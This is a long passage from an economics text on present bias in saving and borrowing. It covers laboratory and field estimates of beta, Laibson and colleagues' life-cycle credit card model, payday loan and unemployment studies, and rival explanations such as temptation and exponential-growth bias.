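In the three-day experiment by Cerrone and colleagues, people already treated tomorrow as part of the future. The present may end even sooner, because in a 2018 experiment by Augenblick, described by Imai and colleagues, a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias. Imai and colleagues find that estimates of present bias over money depend on how long subjects wait for a payment that is supposedly immediate. Such a wait can't explain the weak present bias over money at Berkeley, where subjects received same-day payments in cash before leaving the laboratory.

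If "now" lasts hours or a day, the laboratory estimates fit most naturally into models with very short periods, such as Maxted's. In that model, a naive person with a ρ of 2 spends β^(−1/2) times as much as an exponential discounter with the same wealth. That is 6 percent more if β is 0.89 (the Berkeley estimate for effort), 15 percent more if it is 0.75 (the pooled estimate for non-monetary rewards), and 89 percent more if it is 0.281 (Reddinger's estimate).

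Many saving models use yearly periods, which treat a whole year's spending as immediate. The length of the period may not matter much for someone living off a large stock of accessible wealth. Suppose a naive person with logarithmic utility, a δ of 1 and a β of 0.75 has savings that must last 40 years and earn no interest. Under her long-run preferences, she would spend 2.5 percent of them in the first year. She instead spends 3.3 percent, whether the model uses daily or yearly periods.

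The difference is large within the year. If the same person has to make a paycheck last 30 days and "now" lasts a day, she has 40 percent of the money left after 15 days, instead of the 50 percent she would have if she spent evenly. A yearly model cannot produce this shortage because it has no decisions within the year, so it can leave out part of the reason people run out of cash before payday.

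The length of "now" also determines how illiquid an asset must be to protect savings. In Laibson's golden eggs model, people have to arrange the sale of an illiquid asset one period ahead, which means a year's notice if periods are years. If "now" lasts a day, an account that takes two or three days to release money would have the same effect, provided its owner can't borrow in the meantime.

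## Estimating β from household balance sheets

Laboratory experiments involve small payments or an hour or two of dull work, so they may not show how people treat their own savings. Economists have also estimated β from what households owe and own. Laibson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle*, look for the preferences that would lead simulated households to hold the same debts and wealth as American households of the same age. They estimate a β of 0.53, a δ of 0.99 and a relative risk aversion, ρ, of 1.9. The standard error of β is 0.11, giving a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.31 to 0.75.

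The *Review of Financial Studies* published the paper in 2026. An abstract that Laibson and colleagues posted with NBER still gives a β of 0.50 and a ρ of 1.3, which come from an earlier draft.

### The simulated households

Households in the model make decisions from age 20 and live to 90 at most. Their income follows the average path by age, which peaks at 47, with two kinds of shock around it. One lasts a single year, while 84 percent of the other carries over into the next year. The number of children and other dependants changes with age, and households care somewhat about leaving a bequest. Laibson and colleagues assume that the households are naive.

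Households in the model can hold a liquid asset that earns 2 percent a year after tax and inflation, or borrow on a credit card at a real rate of 10.6 percent, up to a limit. They can also buy an illiquid asset that, like a house, provides consumption worth 5 percent of its value each year. Selling it costs 48 percent of its value at age 20, 25 percent at 50 and 6 percent at 70. This falling cost roughly represents how people pay down their mortgages and gain access to their pension accounts as they age.

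### Sixteen statistics

The data come from the Survey of Consumer Finances between 1995 and 2013. Laibson and colleagues keep households that have a credit card and whose head finished high school but has no college degree. They calculate four statistics for each of four age groups (21–30, 31–40, 41–50 and 51–60), which makes sixteen:

- the share of households that carry card debt from month to month
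- average card debt, relative to average income at that age
- average net wealth among households with card debt, relative to the same income
- average net wealth among households without card debt, relative to the same income

Economists call statistics used in this way "moments". In the data, 64 percent of households in their twenties carry card debt. That is well above the 45 percent of all American families who did so in 2025, partly because the sample leaves out college graduates and people without cards. Households in their fifties that carry card debt still have net wealth equal to 4.65 years' income, most of it illiquid.

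Laibson and colleagues count only debt balances with an interest rate above 5 percent, to exclude promotional offers. They also double the balances that people report, because the total reported in surveys is far below the total in lenders' records.

### The method of simulated moments

No formula gives the debts and wealth that a particular β would produce, so Laibson and colleagues find the best values by trial and error:

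1. They estimate incomes, family sizes and credit limits directly from survey data, and set the interest rates.
2. They pick trial values of β, δ and ρ.
3. They work backwards from age 90 to find what a household with these preferences would do at every age, income and level of wealth.
4. They simulate 10,000 households from age 20, each with its own random run of good and bad years.
5. They calculate the same sixteen statistics for the simulated households.
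6. They score the misfit between the two sets of statistics and repeat the process with new values until the score stops falling.

The misfit score is

q = Σ [(simulated statistic − actual statistic) / standard error of the actual statistic]²

so a gap counts for more when the survey measures the statistic precisely. For example, 64.0 percent of real households in their twenties carry card debt, with a standard error of 2.1 points. The best present-biased model predicts 60.5 percent. The gap is 1.7 standard errors and adds about 3 to the score. The best exponential model predicts 30.9 percent, a gap of nearly 16 standard errors, which adds about 250.

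A search of this kind can stop at values that are better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Laibson and colleagues therefore start each search from at least twenty different points. In calculating standard errors, they allow for uncertainty about the incomes, family sizes and credit limits estimated in the first step, but treat the interest rates as exactly known. If they had treated the other inputs as known too, the standard error of β would have been about half as large.

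### How well the two models fit

| | Survey data | Present-biased (β = 0.53, δ = 0.99) | Exponential (β = 1, δ = 0.96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with card debt, ages 21–30 | 64% | 61% | 31% |
| Share with card debt, ages 51–60 | 50% | 48% | 26% |
| Card debt as a share of income, ages 21–30 | 11% | 10% | 4% |
| Years of income held, ages 21–30, with card debt | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Years of income held, ages 21–30, no card debt | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
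| Years of income held, ages 51–60, with card debt | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Years of income held, ages 51–60, no card debt | 8.1 | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Misfit score | | 77 | 760 |

The exponential model's misfit is ten times as large, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from predicting too few borrowers. Indarte's *Credit Card Borrowing in Heterogeneous-Agent Models* describes this as a general problem with standard models. In these models, expensive credit deters households from borrowing, so many hold exactly zero liquid wealth.

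Most of the present-biased model's misfit comes from wealth. About a third of it comes from a single statistic, the wealth of households in their twenties without card debt, which is too high in the simulation.

Formal tests reject both models. The present-biased model's test score is 97, and if the model were exactly right, the score would exceed 27.7 only one time in a hundred. The exponential model scores 301 against a threshold of 29.1. Any model this simple would probably fail, because it has to match sixteen precise statistics with two or three free parameters. But the rejection means the standard error of 0.11 understates the uncertainty about β, because that standard error is valid only if the model is correct.

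The model also predicts how much of an unexpected $1,000 households spend, a quantity not used in the estimation. Simulated households spend 31 percent within a year in their twenties and 13 percent in their fifties. Real households also spend less of a windfall as they age, but studies find that they spend 15 to 25 percent on nondurable goods in the first three months alone. The model's households therefore spend windfalls too slowly, despite their low β.

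### Why the data can separate β from δ

A household that borrows a dollar on its credit card this year owes $1.106 next year. Under the exponential estimates, it borrows only if a dollar is worth at least 6 percent more to it now than it expects a dollar to be worth next year (0.96 × 1.106 is 1.06), which usually happens only in a bad year. Under the present-biased estimates, it borrows even if a dollar now is worth only 58 percent of what it expects a dollar to be worth next year.

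Retirement wealth depends on the weight people give to the distant future. The present-biased household gives less weight than the exponential one to utility next year, but more to utility thirty years away (0.38 compared with 0.29). In good years it puts spare money into the illiquid asset, confident that it will not need the money soon. It then overspends and borrows. The simulation overstates how much these deposits depend on good years because it leaves out mortgage payments and other regular saving.

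Household balance sheets do not sharply separate β from δ. Based on the sensitivities that Laibson and colleagues report, raising β by 0.1 and lowering δ by 0.004 leaves the wealth of indebted households in their fifties about the same and reduces the share of households in their twenties with card debt by only about 2 percentage points. Small differences in the data or the model can therefore change the estimate of β substantially.

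Laibson and colleagues show the same thing by re-estimating β with some of the statistics left out. Without the card debt statistics, β rises to 0.76, and the model predicts that only 44 percent of households in their twenties borrow. Without the wealth statistics, β falls to 0.48, and the simulated households accumulate too little wealth. Leaving out only the wealth of households with card debt gives a β of 0.27. If the model is correct, these estimates should differ only by sampling error.

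Most other changes to the model move the estimate of β further below 1. The estimate is 0.30 if households can never sell the illiquid asset and 0.21 if income shocks have twice the variance. Assuming sophisticated households gives a β of 0.57 when ρ is 2, although jumps in their saving make this estimate fragile. Laibson and colleagues conclude that β reliably lies between roughly 0.3 and 0.8.

An early version of the paper, by Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman (2007), used somewhat different statistics and gave less support for strong present bias. When it estimated risk aversion together with the discount factors, the short-term discount rate was 15 percent and the long-term rate was 3.8 percent, which implies a β of about 0.9.

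In this model, differences in impatience alone cannot explain why households borrow on credit cards while building up wealth. When Laibson and colleagues let δ vary across exponential households, the misfit fell from 760 to 364, still far above the 77 obtained with present bias. The simulated households impatient enough to borrow on cards were too impatient to build up as much wealth as real borrowers do. Those in their fifties with card debt held wealth equal to 2.4 years' income, about half the actual figure.

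### The interest rate problem

The low estimate of β depends on the interest rate on card debt being much higher than the return on illiquid wealth. Kaplan and Violante's two-asset model produces plenty of borrowing with a β of 1. Its households pay a real rate of 6 percent on debt and earn 6.3 percent on illiquid wealth, so even a patient household can gain by borrowing instead of selling its illiquid assets.

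Laibson and colleagues re-estimated their own model as they moved its interest rates step by step towards Kaplan and Violante's:

| Real card rate | Return on illiquid wealth | Return on liquid wealth | Estimated β | Misfit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 0.59 | 164 |
| 9.4% | 5.3% | 1.2% | 0.59 | 131 |
| 8.3% | 5.6% | 0.3% | 0.78 | 136 |
| 7.1% | 6.0% | −0.6% | 0.94 | 148 |
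| 6.0% | 6.3% | −1.5% | 1.04 | 172 |

The first row leaves out the bequest motive, as Kaplan and Violante do, so its β is not exactly 0.53. The misfit barely changes between the first row and the last, so we cannot tell from these sixteen statistics which set of rates is right. With the lowest card rate, though, the model predicts that 74 percent of households in their fifties carry card debt, but only 50 percent do.

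Laibson and colleagues regard the card rate as the most important of the three, but modest changes to it alone have little effect. The estimated β is 0.50 with a card rate of 9 percent and 0.54 with a rate of 12 percent. The gap between the cost of debt and the return on illiquid wealth has to nearly close before β approaches 1.

To estimate the rate households effectively pay on credit card debt, Laibson and colleagues start from the average card rate in Federal Reserve data and subtract inflation. They also subtract the bankruptcy rate among households with cards, because people who go bankrupt do not repay everything they owe. Kaplan and Violante's 6 percent rate is weaker evidence of what households pay, because they chose it to make their model match the amount of borrowing.

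The 10.6 percent figure may still be too high. It subtracts bankruptcies by number, but bankrupt households probably owe more than the average cardholder. It also ignores people who stop paying without going bankrupt. *Bankruptcy and Delinquency in a Model of Unsecured Debt* reports that 40 percent of people 60 or 90 days behind on their debts owe less a quarter later, because they made payments, received debt forgiveness, or both. But to bring the real cost down from 10.6 to 6 percent, borrowers would have to default on a further 4.6 percent of their balances every year, and default also harms them in other ways, such as by damaging their credit records.

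An average also hides differences between borrowers. *Heterogeneity in the Credit Card Market* (Chatterjee and Eyigungor, 2023) analyses account records in which people with low incomes and credit scores pay higher interest rates but also default more often. The higher rates raise the amount these borrowers can expect to repay, while the more frequent defaults lower it.

Promotional offers are less of a problem because the borrowing statistics exclude balances at 5 percent interest or less. Real card rates have risen since the survey years, to about 18 percent. Even if borrowers left 5 percent of their balances unpaid each year, they would pay about 13 percent. On balance, a real rate near 6 percent looks too low for ordinary card debt.

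Households may also misjudge returns. Laibson and colleagues tried an exponential model in which people expect illiquid wealth to earn 10 percent when it earns 5. This assumption reduced the misfit from 760 to 148. Someone too optimistic about house prices can therefore borrow on credit cards while building up home equity, even without present bias.

### Which households the estimate describes

The main estimate covers high school graduates with credit cards, who made up a large part of the American population between 1995 and 2013. For households whose head did not finish high school, β is 0.69 (standard error 0.16). For college graduates, it is 0.79 (standard error 0.22), which is statistically indistinguishable from 1.

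Restricting the sample to cardholders leaves out people whom lenders turn down, who may have the least cash. The model also does not let a household have card debt and liquid savings at the same time. Vihriala notes that around 30 percent of American households hold substantial amounts of both. A lack of cash alone cannot explain their card debt, so a β that fits it may also reflect something else, such as a wish to keep money ready for bills that require cash.

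### Estimates from other settings

Laibson and colleagues compare their result with other field estimates. Paserman (2008) and DellaVigna and colleagues (2017) studied job search among unemployed people, and Fang and Silverman (2009) studied welfare recipients. Skiba and Tobacman (2018) used records of payday loans, which are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. Jones and Mahajan (2015) ran an experiment with tax refunds, and Martinez, Meier and Sprenger (2022) looked at when people file their taxes. The table adds two studies described below, *Consumer Spending During Unemployment* (Ganong and Noel, 2019) and *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2022).

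| Setting | Study | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| Card debt and wealth over the life cycle | Laibson and colleagues | 0.53 |
| Job search, low-income workers | Paserman | 0.40 |
| Job search, high-income workers | Paserman | 0.89 |
| Job search in Hungary | DellaVigna and colleagues | 0.58 |
| Spending during unemployment | Ganong and Noel | 0.5 for a quarter of people, 0.9 for the rest |
| Welfare recipients | Fang and Silverman | 0.36 |
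| Payday loans, borrowing records | Skiba and Tobacman | 0.50 |
| Payday loans, experiment with borrowers | Allcott and colleagues | 0.74 to 0.83 |
| Tax refunds, low-income households | Jones and Mahajan | 0.34 |
| Tax filing, low-income households | Martinez and colleagues | 0.86 |

The estimates vary with the method as well as the setting. The two payday studies reach quite different answers for similar borrowers. Skiba and Tobacman infer β from how long people keep borrowing before they default. Allcott and colleagues point out a difficulty with this approach, which Heidhues and Strack identified in 2019. A time-consistent person could produce any pattern of timing, given the right unobserved shocks. For example, a patient borrower might renew a loan several times in the hope of a good month, and default when it does not come. Researchers can therefore estimate β from timing only by making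 assumptions about these shocks. Martinez and colleagues, however, found that their tax filing estimate was not very sensitive to such assumptions.

### Spending when unemployment benefits run out

Ganong and Noel tested for present bias using a predictable fall in income, because anyone with a bank account can prepare for one by saving. A tax rebate is a less clear test, since people who spend it at once may have been unable to borrow against it earlier.

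Ganong and Noel used anonymised JPMorgan Chase bank records to follow 182,000 households that received unemployment benefits between 2014 and 2016, when benefits in most American states stopped after six months. Spending on nondurable goods fell by 6 percent when people lost their jobs and by less than 1 percent a month while they received benefits. It then dropped by 12 percent when the benefits ended. People cut back on groceries and medical copayments, so they were not just delaying luxuries.

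Differences between states support the view that losing benefits caused the drop. In Florida, where benefits lasted four months, spending dropped after four months. In New Jersey, many people received their last paycheck and first benefit payment close together, and they spent more that month even though their income was about to fall.

A model with exponential discounting instead predicts that people who have not found work cut their spending a little each month as the end of benefits approaches, rather than sharply in the final month. Failing to find a job in the final month is bad news that could also reduce spending, but the chance of finding one rises only from 19 to 26 percent that month. The rise would have to be more than twice as large to explain the observed drop.

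Present bias does not fit either if everyone has it to the same degree. With a β of 0.5 for everyone, spending falls much too sharply, and the best single value is 1. Ganong and Noel therefore allowed two types of people. In the best fit, a quarter have a β of about 0.5 and spend nearly all their income as it arrives, while the rest have a β of about 0.9. The misfit in spending falls from 350 to 99. When they applied the same preferences to Florida without re-estimating them, the two-type model again fit better than the exponential one, with a misfit of 169 against 406.

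Extreme impatience can produce similar behaviour. A model in which some people discount exponentially but very heavily has a misfit of 148, only slightly worse. However, the impatient group's yearly discount factor has to be 0.002, which gives next year almost no weight. Ganong and Noel also allow that people may not think ahead at all, or may underestimate how much income they are about to lose. Present bias does not easily explain why spending also dropped among households with substantial assets, which would be expected to have a high β.

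### What payday borrowers would pay to stop borrowing

Allcott and colleagues measured present bias by asking borrowers about their future behaviour. They surveyed 1,205 people taking out payday loans at 41 shops in Indiana in early 2019. A typical payday loan costs $15 per $100 borrowed over two weeks, or 391 percent a year.

Borrowers estimated, on average, a 70 percent chance that they would take out another payday loan within eight weeks. Among those who received no reward, 74 percent took one out. The least experienced quarter underestimated their chance by 20 percentage points, while the others predicted correctly on average.

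The borrowers then valued an offer of $100 if they stayed free of payday debt for eight weeks. They expected the offer to reduce their chance of borrowing to 50 percent. A time-consistent person who does not mind risk would value it at about $40. In 30 percent of cases, she would stay out of debt even without the bonus, so she gains the full $100. In another 20 percent, the bonus persuades her to repay when she would rather have borrowed again, so she gains about half of it.

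Borrowers actually valued the offer at about 30 percent more, or roughly $52. They were apparently willing to pay the extra $12 to make their future selves borrow less. This reveals their β^E. A typical loan is about $400, so with fees a borrower owes about $457. Renewing the loan also costs her the bonus, which adds $50 on average as the bonus goes from nothing to $100. Her future self will give this later cost of $507 a weight of only β^E. The gain to her present self from avoiding the loan 20 percent more often is then

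0.2 × (1 − β^E) × $507 = $12

which gives a β^E of about 0.88. The full estimate without risk aversion is 0.87. Because borrowers also disliked risk in a separate test, they should have valued the uncertain bonus at less than $40, so their premium was really larger. Allowing for this lowers β^E to as little as 0.76. Borrowers slightly underestimated how often they would borrow, so Allcott and colleagues put β itself a little lower, between 0.74 and 0.83.

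The result depends on people reporting their beliefs honestly. J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions* reports that people who were offered the bonus borrowed 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent they had predicted. An honest mistake about the bonus does not affect the estimate of β^E, because the calculation uses what people expected. But if they privately expected only half the effect they reported, β^E would be 0.54. Over-optimism about future income could also explain why they underestimated their borrowing, in which case β would be closer to β^E.

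Present bias does fairly little harm to payday borrowers. In a model with a $500 limit on loans, borrowers with these values of β and β^E gain 89 to 96 percent as much from payday loans as time-consistent borrowers do. Allcott and colleagues find that banning the loans would make borrowers worse off, but limits on repeat borrowing might help them.

### Why field estimates are lower than laboratory ones

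Many field estimates are near 0.5, whereas laboratory estimates are about 0.9 for effort and 0.75 for non-monetary rewards as a whole. Part of the gap arises because many laboratory subjects are university students, while most of the field studies cover people with low incomes or expensive debts. In a literature survey cited by Laibson and colleagues, Lockwood reports a typical β of 0.5 for low-income households and 0.9 for high-income ones. However, low income may not cause present bias. A model that understates how badly people need money now will underestimate their β.

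A field estimate of β includes the effect of anything that makes people spend early but is missing from the model. The life-cycle model has unpredictable incomes but no unpredictable expenses such as car repairs or medical bills. It also assumes that households know the return on their illiquid wealth. Experimenters can rule out many of these influences.

The estimate of β also depends on the length of the model's periods. The life-cycle model uses yearly periods, and Laibson and colleagues expect that shorter ones would produce the same credit card borrowing with a β closer to 1. This is consistent with Maxted's continuous-time model, in which even slight present bias eventually leads people to borrow.

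A single β can also misrepresent a population in which present bias varies. The two groups in Ganong and Noel's model have an average β of 0.8, but the single β that best fit the same data was 1. Laibson and colleagues did not try a mixture of βs, so their estimate of 0.53 could describe most households or fall between very different values. If only a quarter of households had a β of 0.5, they would be too few to account for all the card debt, since half to two-thirds of the sample carries some. Many of the less present-biased households would also have to borrow, which is more plausible in a model with short periods.

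## Rival explanations, and whether present-biased people save less

A β of 0.53 fits the balance sheets of American households, but it measures present bias only if the model leaves out nothing else that makes people borrow. The argument from balance sheets to present bias rests on three claims:

1. Many households keep little cash and pay high interest on card debt while owning substantial illiquid wealth.
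2. Households that discount exponentially would not do this.
3. No other departure from the standard model explains the behaviour as well.

The first claim is mostly right. In *Temptation and Commitment*, Attanasio, Kovacs and Moran (2020) estimate that roughly 20 percent of American households own a house but have liquid assets worth less than two weeks' income. Holding little cash is not necessarily costly, though, since the money may earn more in a pension. Credit card debt is clearly expensive, but many households carry it while also holding liquid savings.

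Whether exponential households can match both the wealth and the card debt of real households depends on the card interest rate. Laibson and colleagues searched for combinations of δ and relative risk aversion that would reproduce both. At a real rate of about 11 percent, some combinations reproduce the wealth and others reproduce the debt, but none reproduces both. At a rate near 6 percent, which looks too low for ordinary card debt, exponential households can match both.

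The third claim is the hardest to establish, because it requires a comparison with every serious rival.

### High returns on illiquid assets

Kaplan and Violante explain low cash holdings while keeping exponential discounting. In their model, cash loses about 1.5 percent a year after inflation and illiquid wealth earns 6.3 percent. Suppose a household has a relative risk aversion of 2 and, without a cash buffer, is equally likely to spend $36,000 or $44,000 a year. It would accept steady spending of $39,600 instead, $400 less than its average. If it needs to hold $10,000 in cash to steady its spending, it gives up $780 a year in returns, so it does better to buy the illiquid asset and let its spending vary.

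This explanation needs no unusual psychology, and it accounts for households that own a house, have an empty checking account and quickly spend a small tax rebate. Attanasio and colleagues question its assumption about returns. Kaplan and Violante use the average return on all the liquid assets households hold, of which shares are only a small part. But anyone can buy shares, and they are easy to sell. According to many studies, they also earn a higher risk-adjusted return than housing, even after counting the benefit of living in the house. The low average return therefore partly reflects households' own choices, which the model ought to explain. The objection is not decisive, because shares are a poor buffer if their price falls in the same recession in which their owner loses her job.

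The returns explanation and beta-delta discounting make different predictions about an illiquid account that pays no more than a liquid one. An exponential saver has no use for such an account, but a sophisticated present-biased saver may want it because it stops her later selves from spending the money. Attanasio and colleagues cite several studies in which people wanted illiquidity without any extra return. These studies count against high returns as the only explanation, though they provide little evidence about naive people, who see no need to restrict themselves. High returns also don't explain why someone would borrow at 11 percent to keep an asset that earns 5 percent.

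### Differences in patience

Perhaps everyone discounts exponentially, but some people discount more heavily than others. Small differences have large effects over a lifetime. With logarithmic utility and the same interest rate, spending grows about 2 percent a year faster for someone with a δ of 0.98 than for someone with a δ of 0.96. After 30 years, the more patient person's spending, as a multiple of its starting level, is 86 percent higher than the other person's, and she has to save a good deal to fund it. In *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020) note that economic models match the very unequal distribution of wealth much better when they allow even limited differences in discounting.

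These differences can explain why one household borrows and another saves, but they have trouble explaining why a single household does both. Laibson and colleagues found this when they let δ vary between exponential households. The differences also don't explain broken plans, because an impatient exponential person who decides in January to pay off her card by June will do so unless her circumstances change.

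### Temptation

Gul and Pesendorfer suppose that people find it unpleasant to resist temptation. In the version of their model that Attanasio and colleagues use, leaving aside housing, a person's utility in each period is

u(c) − λ[u(c̃) − u(c)]

Here c is what she spends, c̃ is the most she could have spent, and λ measures how strongly unused spending power tempts her. She discounts future periods exponentially. If λ is zero, this is the standard model.

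With these preferences, spare cash can make a person worse off even if she doesn't spend it. Take someone with logarithmic utility and a temptation parameter λ of 0.2 who has $2,000 within reach and spends $1,000 of it this month. She is only as well off this month as if she had spent $871 with no temptation to resist. Locking away the other $1,000 would remove the temptation, so she has a reason to own illiquid assets whatever their return. A mortgage also helps, because it requires her to build home equity every month.

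Attanasio and colleagues fitted the model to American data on spending, assets and housing. It reproduces the large share of households that are wealthy hand-to-mouth, even though its liquid asset earns as much as stocks do after allowing for risk. It also fits recent studies of windfalls, which find that the share spent falls only slowly as windfalls grow. In a model that relies on high returns, a household that receives a large sum will pay the transaction cost to invest it, and so spends very little. The evidence therefore favours temptation over high returns, but it is less help in distinguishing temptation from present bias, since Maxted's present-biased people also spend more than exponential ones at every level of wealth.

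Temptation and present bias can produce identical spending. Suppose the person with 300 units has β, δ and λ all equal to 1. In period 3 she spends everything she has left, so she resists no temptation. Working backwards, she spends two-thirds of her remaining wealth in period 2 and half of the 300 in period 1. Her spending is therefore 150, 100 and 50, the same as for the person with a β of 0.5.

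Her smoothing condition shows why. If she can't borrow and holds all her wealth in liquid form, it is

(1 + λ)u′(cₜ) = δ(1 + r)[(1 + λ)u′(cₜ₊₁) − λu′(c̃ₜ₊₁)]

An extra dollar saved lets her spend more next period, but it also gives her more to resist, and the last term subtracts this cost. With logarithmic utility, someone who spends a fixed share m of her wealth next period has an effective discount factor of

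m × δ/(1 + λ) + (1 − m) × δ

The tempted person has the same effective discount factor as a sophisticated beta-delta person with a β of 1/(1 + λ). Both act most impatiently when they are short of cash.

The two models still differ in what people plan and what they would pay for. The tempted person always meant to spend 100 in period 2, while the naive present-biased person meant to spend 75. A sophisticated present-biased person also expects to spend 100, but she would pay for different restrictions than the tempted person would. Suppose a bank offers to lock up, until period 3, 50 of the 150 units left after period 1. Neither person would spend those 50 units in period 2 anyway, so the sophisticated person gains nothing from the offer. The tempted person would pay for it because she would no longer have to resist spending them.

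An experimenter could separate the models by asking people to pay to remove options they never use. Saving data separate them less well. *Estimating Temptation and Commitment Over the Life-Cycle* (Kovacs, Low and Moran, 2016) estimates the strength of temptation from a smoothing condition and from households' liquid and illiquid wealth, but the 300-unit example shows that such evidence may fit present bias equally well.

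Whether these households undersave depends on which model is right. A tempted person's preferences do not change over time, so she saves as much as she thinks best given the temptations she faces. She would be better off with fewer temptations, but she has no conflict between her present and future selves that would make her save less than she planned.

### Misjudging compound growth

Some people save too little because they underestimate what their savings will earn. Goda, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Retirement Savings Using Survey Measures of Exponential-Growth Bias and Present Bias*, describe this error with a number, α. At a constant interest rate r, a person believes that a dollar will grow in n years to

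(1 + αr)ⁿ + (1 − α)rn

α measures how fully a person accounts for compound interest. Someone with an α of 1 estimates growth correctly, while someone with an α of 0 adds the same interest every year and ignores interest on interest. At 5 percent annual interest, $1,000 grows to $7,040 in 40 years, but a person with an α of 0 expects $3,000. A person with an α of 0.55, the average in the survey by Goda and colleagues, expects about $3,860.

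The error also makes it seem easy to catch up later. At 5 percent interest, a 45-year-old has to save $2,650 to have as much at 65 as if she had saved $1,000 at 25. Someone who ignores compounding thinks $1,500 is enough.

Many people underestimate compound growth. Goda and colleagues asked participants to value five investments and paid them for accuracy. About 32 percent treated growth as linear, another 39 percent underestimated it less severely, and only 20 percent were accurate. Unlike present bias, underestimating growth is plainly a mistake, so we can assess a person's welfare without choosing which of her selves to favour.

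Misjudging compound growth cannot replace present bias as an explanation of card debt, because the error is largest over long periods and almost disappears over short ones. Someone who ignores compounding still sees that a card charging 22 percent costs far more than a savings account pays. Present bias, by contrast, has its full effect as soon as a cost moves from today to tomorrow. A present-biased person may also gain by committing to a plan early, whereas someone who misjudges growth needs the freedom to revise her plan, because her estimates improve as retirement approaches and an early commitment would lock in her worst one.

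### Inattention and inertia

A household may undersave because it isn't paying attention. It may leave money in a checking account while a card balance accumulates interest, or stay out of a pension because nobody has looked at the form. The best evidence for this explanation comes from pensions, where Choukhmane's modest switching cost can account for how workers respond to automatic enrolment.

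Inertia leads people to keep their current arrangements, whether good or bad for them. A worker prone to inertia would leave her old pension alone when she changes jobs and wouldn't seek out a payday loan. A naive present-biased person postpones an action if it is unpleasant now, but acts promptly if it gives her money to spend. Early pension withdrawals therefore fit present bias better than inertia. Inattention is a more plausible explanation for mistakes that bring no immediate pleasure, such as leaving money in a checking account that pays no interest.

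None of these rival explanations accounts for the whole household balance sheet as simply as present bias does, but they and present bias can all be true at once. A household could invest in a house for the return, yet neglect its pension and borrow on a card because of present bias.

### Do present-biased people have smaller pensions?

Economists can measure individuals' preferences and compare them with the same individuals' wealth, instead of inferring present bias from balance sheets. Goda and colleagues did this for 2,315 American adults in two nationally representative internet panels in 2014 and 2015. They asked people to make hypothetical choices between $100 today and a larger sum in 12 months, and between $120 in 12 months and a larger sum in 24 months. Each person answered five questions of each kind, which narrowed down the later sum they considered as good as the earlier one.

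The table shows how much more people had in retirement savings at 65 if they scored one standard deviation higher on a trait. The comparison holds constant the other traits in the table, as well as income, education, attitudes to risk and family circumstances. People in their sixties had an average of $187,000 in retirement savings.

| Trait | Difference in retirement savings at 65 |
|---|---|
| Less present bias (higher β) | $19,000 |
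| Better understanding of compound growth (higher α) | $20,000 |
| More long-run patience (higher δ) | $22,000 |
| Financial literacy | $18,000 |
| Cognitive ability | $11,000 (not statistically significant) |

Pensions are about 10 percent smaller for each standard deviation increase in present bias. People who are more present-biased also have about $14,000 less in savings outside retirement accounts at 65, and they hold a larger share of their assets in housing, as the golden eggs argument predicts. The differences in retirement savings are small among young people and grow with age. Present bias and growth bias are almost uncorrelated, so they appear to be separate problems.

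The effect is modest. Goda and colleagues calculate that a person who saves only about $13 more a month from age 25, at a 5 percent return, will have $20,000 more at 65. They estimate that removing both biases would raise retirement savings by about 12 percent, if both cause people to save less.

Measurement error probably hides part of the association. In another American sample that Goda and colleagues cite, repeated measurements of the same person's β had a correlation of only 0.36. Random error of that size would make a true difference of about 17 percent per standard deviation look like 10 percent.

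Other results fit the theory less well. The average β was 1.02, so the survey provides no evidence that Americans are present-biased on average, although 57 percent of individuals had a β below 1. Measured present bias was unrelated to unsecured debt, which it should affect most under the beta-delta model. The debt figures came in broad bands, so this is a weak test. But people with less present bias were, if anything, slightly more likely to have taken out a payday loan.

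### Patience and wealth in Denmark

Epper and colleagues had better data on wealth. In February 2015 they ran an online experiment with 3,620 Danes born between 1973 and 1983, and linked the participants' choices to official records of their assets and debts. Participants divided real money between dates, and the study measured patience as the share they moved from a payment 8 weeks away to one 16 weeks away, at five interest rates. Both dates were in the future, so β should not affect this measure.

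Epper and colleagues found that the most patient third of their sample ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in the wealth distribution for their age than the least patient third, in every year from 2001 to 2015. In 2015 the most patient third had about 215,000 kroner ($33,000) more wealth. Patience predicted wealth about as well as education and half as well as parents' wealth. When the researchers controlled for 70 other characteristics, including income, school grades and parental wealth, three-quarters of the association between patience and wealth remained.

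Epper and colleagues compared how much people saved when the earlier of two payment dates was today with how much they saved when it was eight weeks away. A little under a third were present-biased, saving less when the earlier date was today, and a little over a third had the opposite bias. Neither bias was significantly related to wealth.

The Danish results are evidence that differences in patience help cause differences in wealth. They are weaker evidence against present bias, because the experiment was poorly suited to finding it. People generally show little present bias in choices about money, and the bank transfers took a day to arrive, so even the "today" payments were not immediate. Epper and colleagues suspect that some of the measured biases were errors. Only 13 percent of the people they invited completed the experiment, although participants' incomes and wealth were fairly close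 to those of other Danes their age.

### Present bias and card debt

Evidence on credit card debt supports present bias more strongly. In experiments published in 2010, Meier and Sprenger found that people with more present bias owed more on their credit cards, as Kuchler and Pagel (2019) report in *Sticking to Your Plan*. Goda and colleagues did not find this association for unsecured debt in general.

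Low wealth can itself make people look present-biased. Suppose a woman with a β of 1 and a monthly δ close to 1 has no cash and will owe a $20 late fee unless she pays a $100 bill today. She prefers $100 today to $115 in a month. But she prefers $115 in 13 months to $100 in 12 months, because she expects to have some cash by then. An experimenter who doesn't know about the bill will infer a β below 0.87. In a survey of many such people, present bias will be correlated with low savings and high debt even if it causes neither. Goda and colleagues found that allowing for debts and housing wealth hardly changed their results, but those are imperfect measures of how short of cash someone was on the day. Epper and colleagues have a stronger test for patience. They used a survey of 2,548 Danes aged 18 to 21 and found that the answers predicted wealth some 30 years later. Later wealth can't have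 caused the earlier answers, though a wealthy family could have made a young person both more patient and richer later on. None of these studies has a comparable test for present bias.

Kuchler and Pagel reduce the problem by measuring present bias from spending and comparing what people did with what they had planned. They studied 516 users of ReadyForZero, an American website that helped people manage their debts, between 2009 and 2012. The average user owed $13,808 on credit cards and received $3,778 a month in regular pay. When they joined, users chose how much debt they wanted to pay off each month. On average they planned to pay off $2,482 in the first 90 days but paid off $734.

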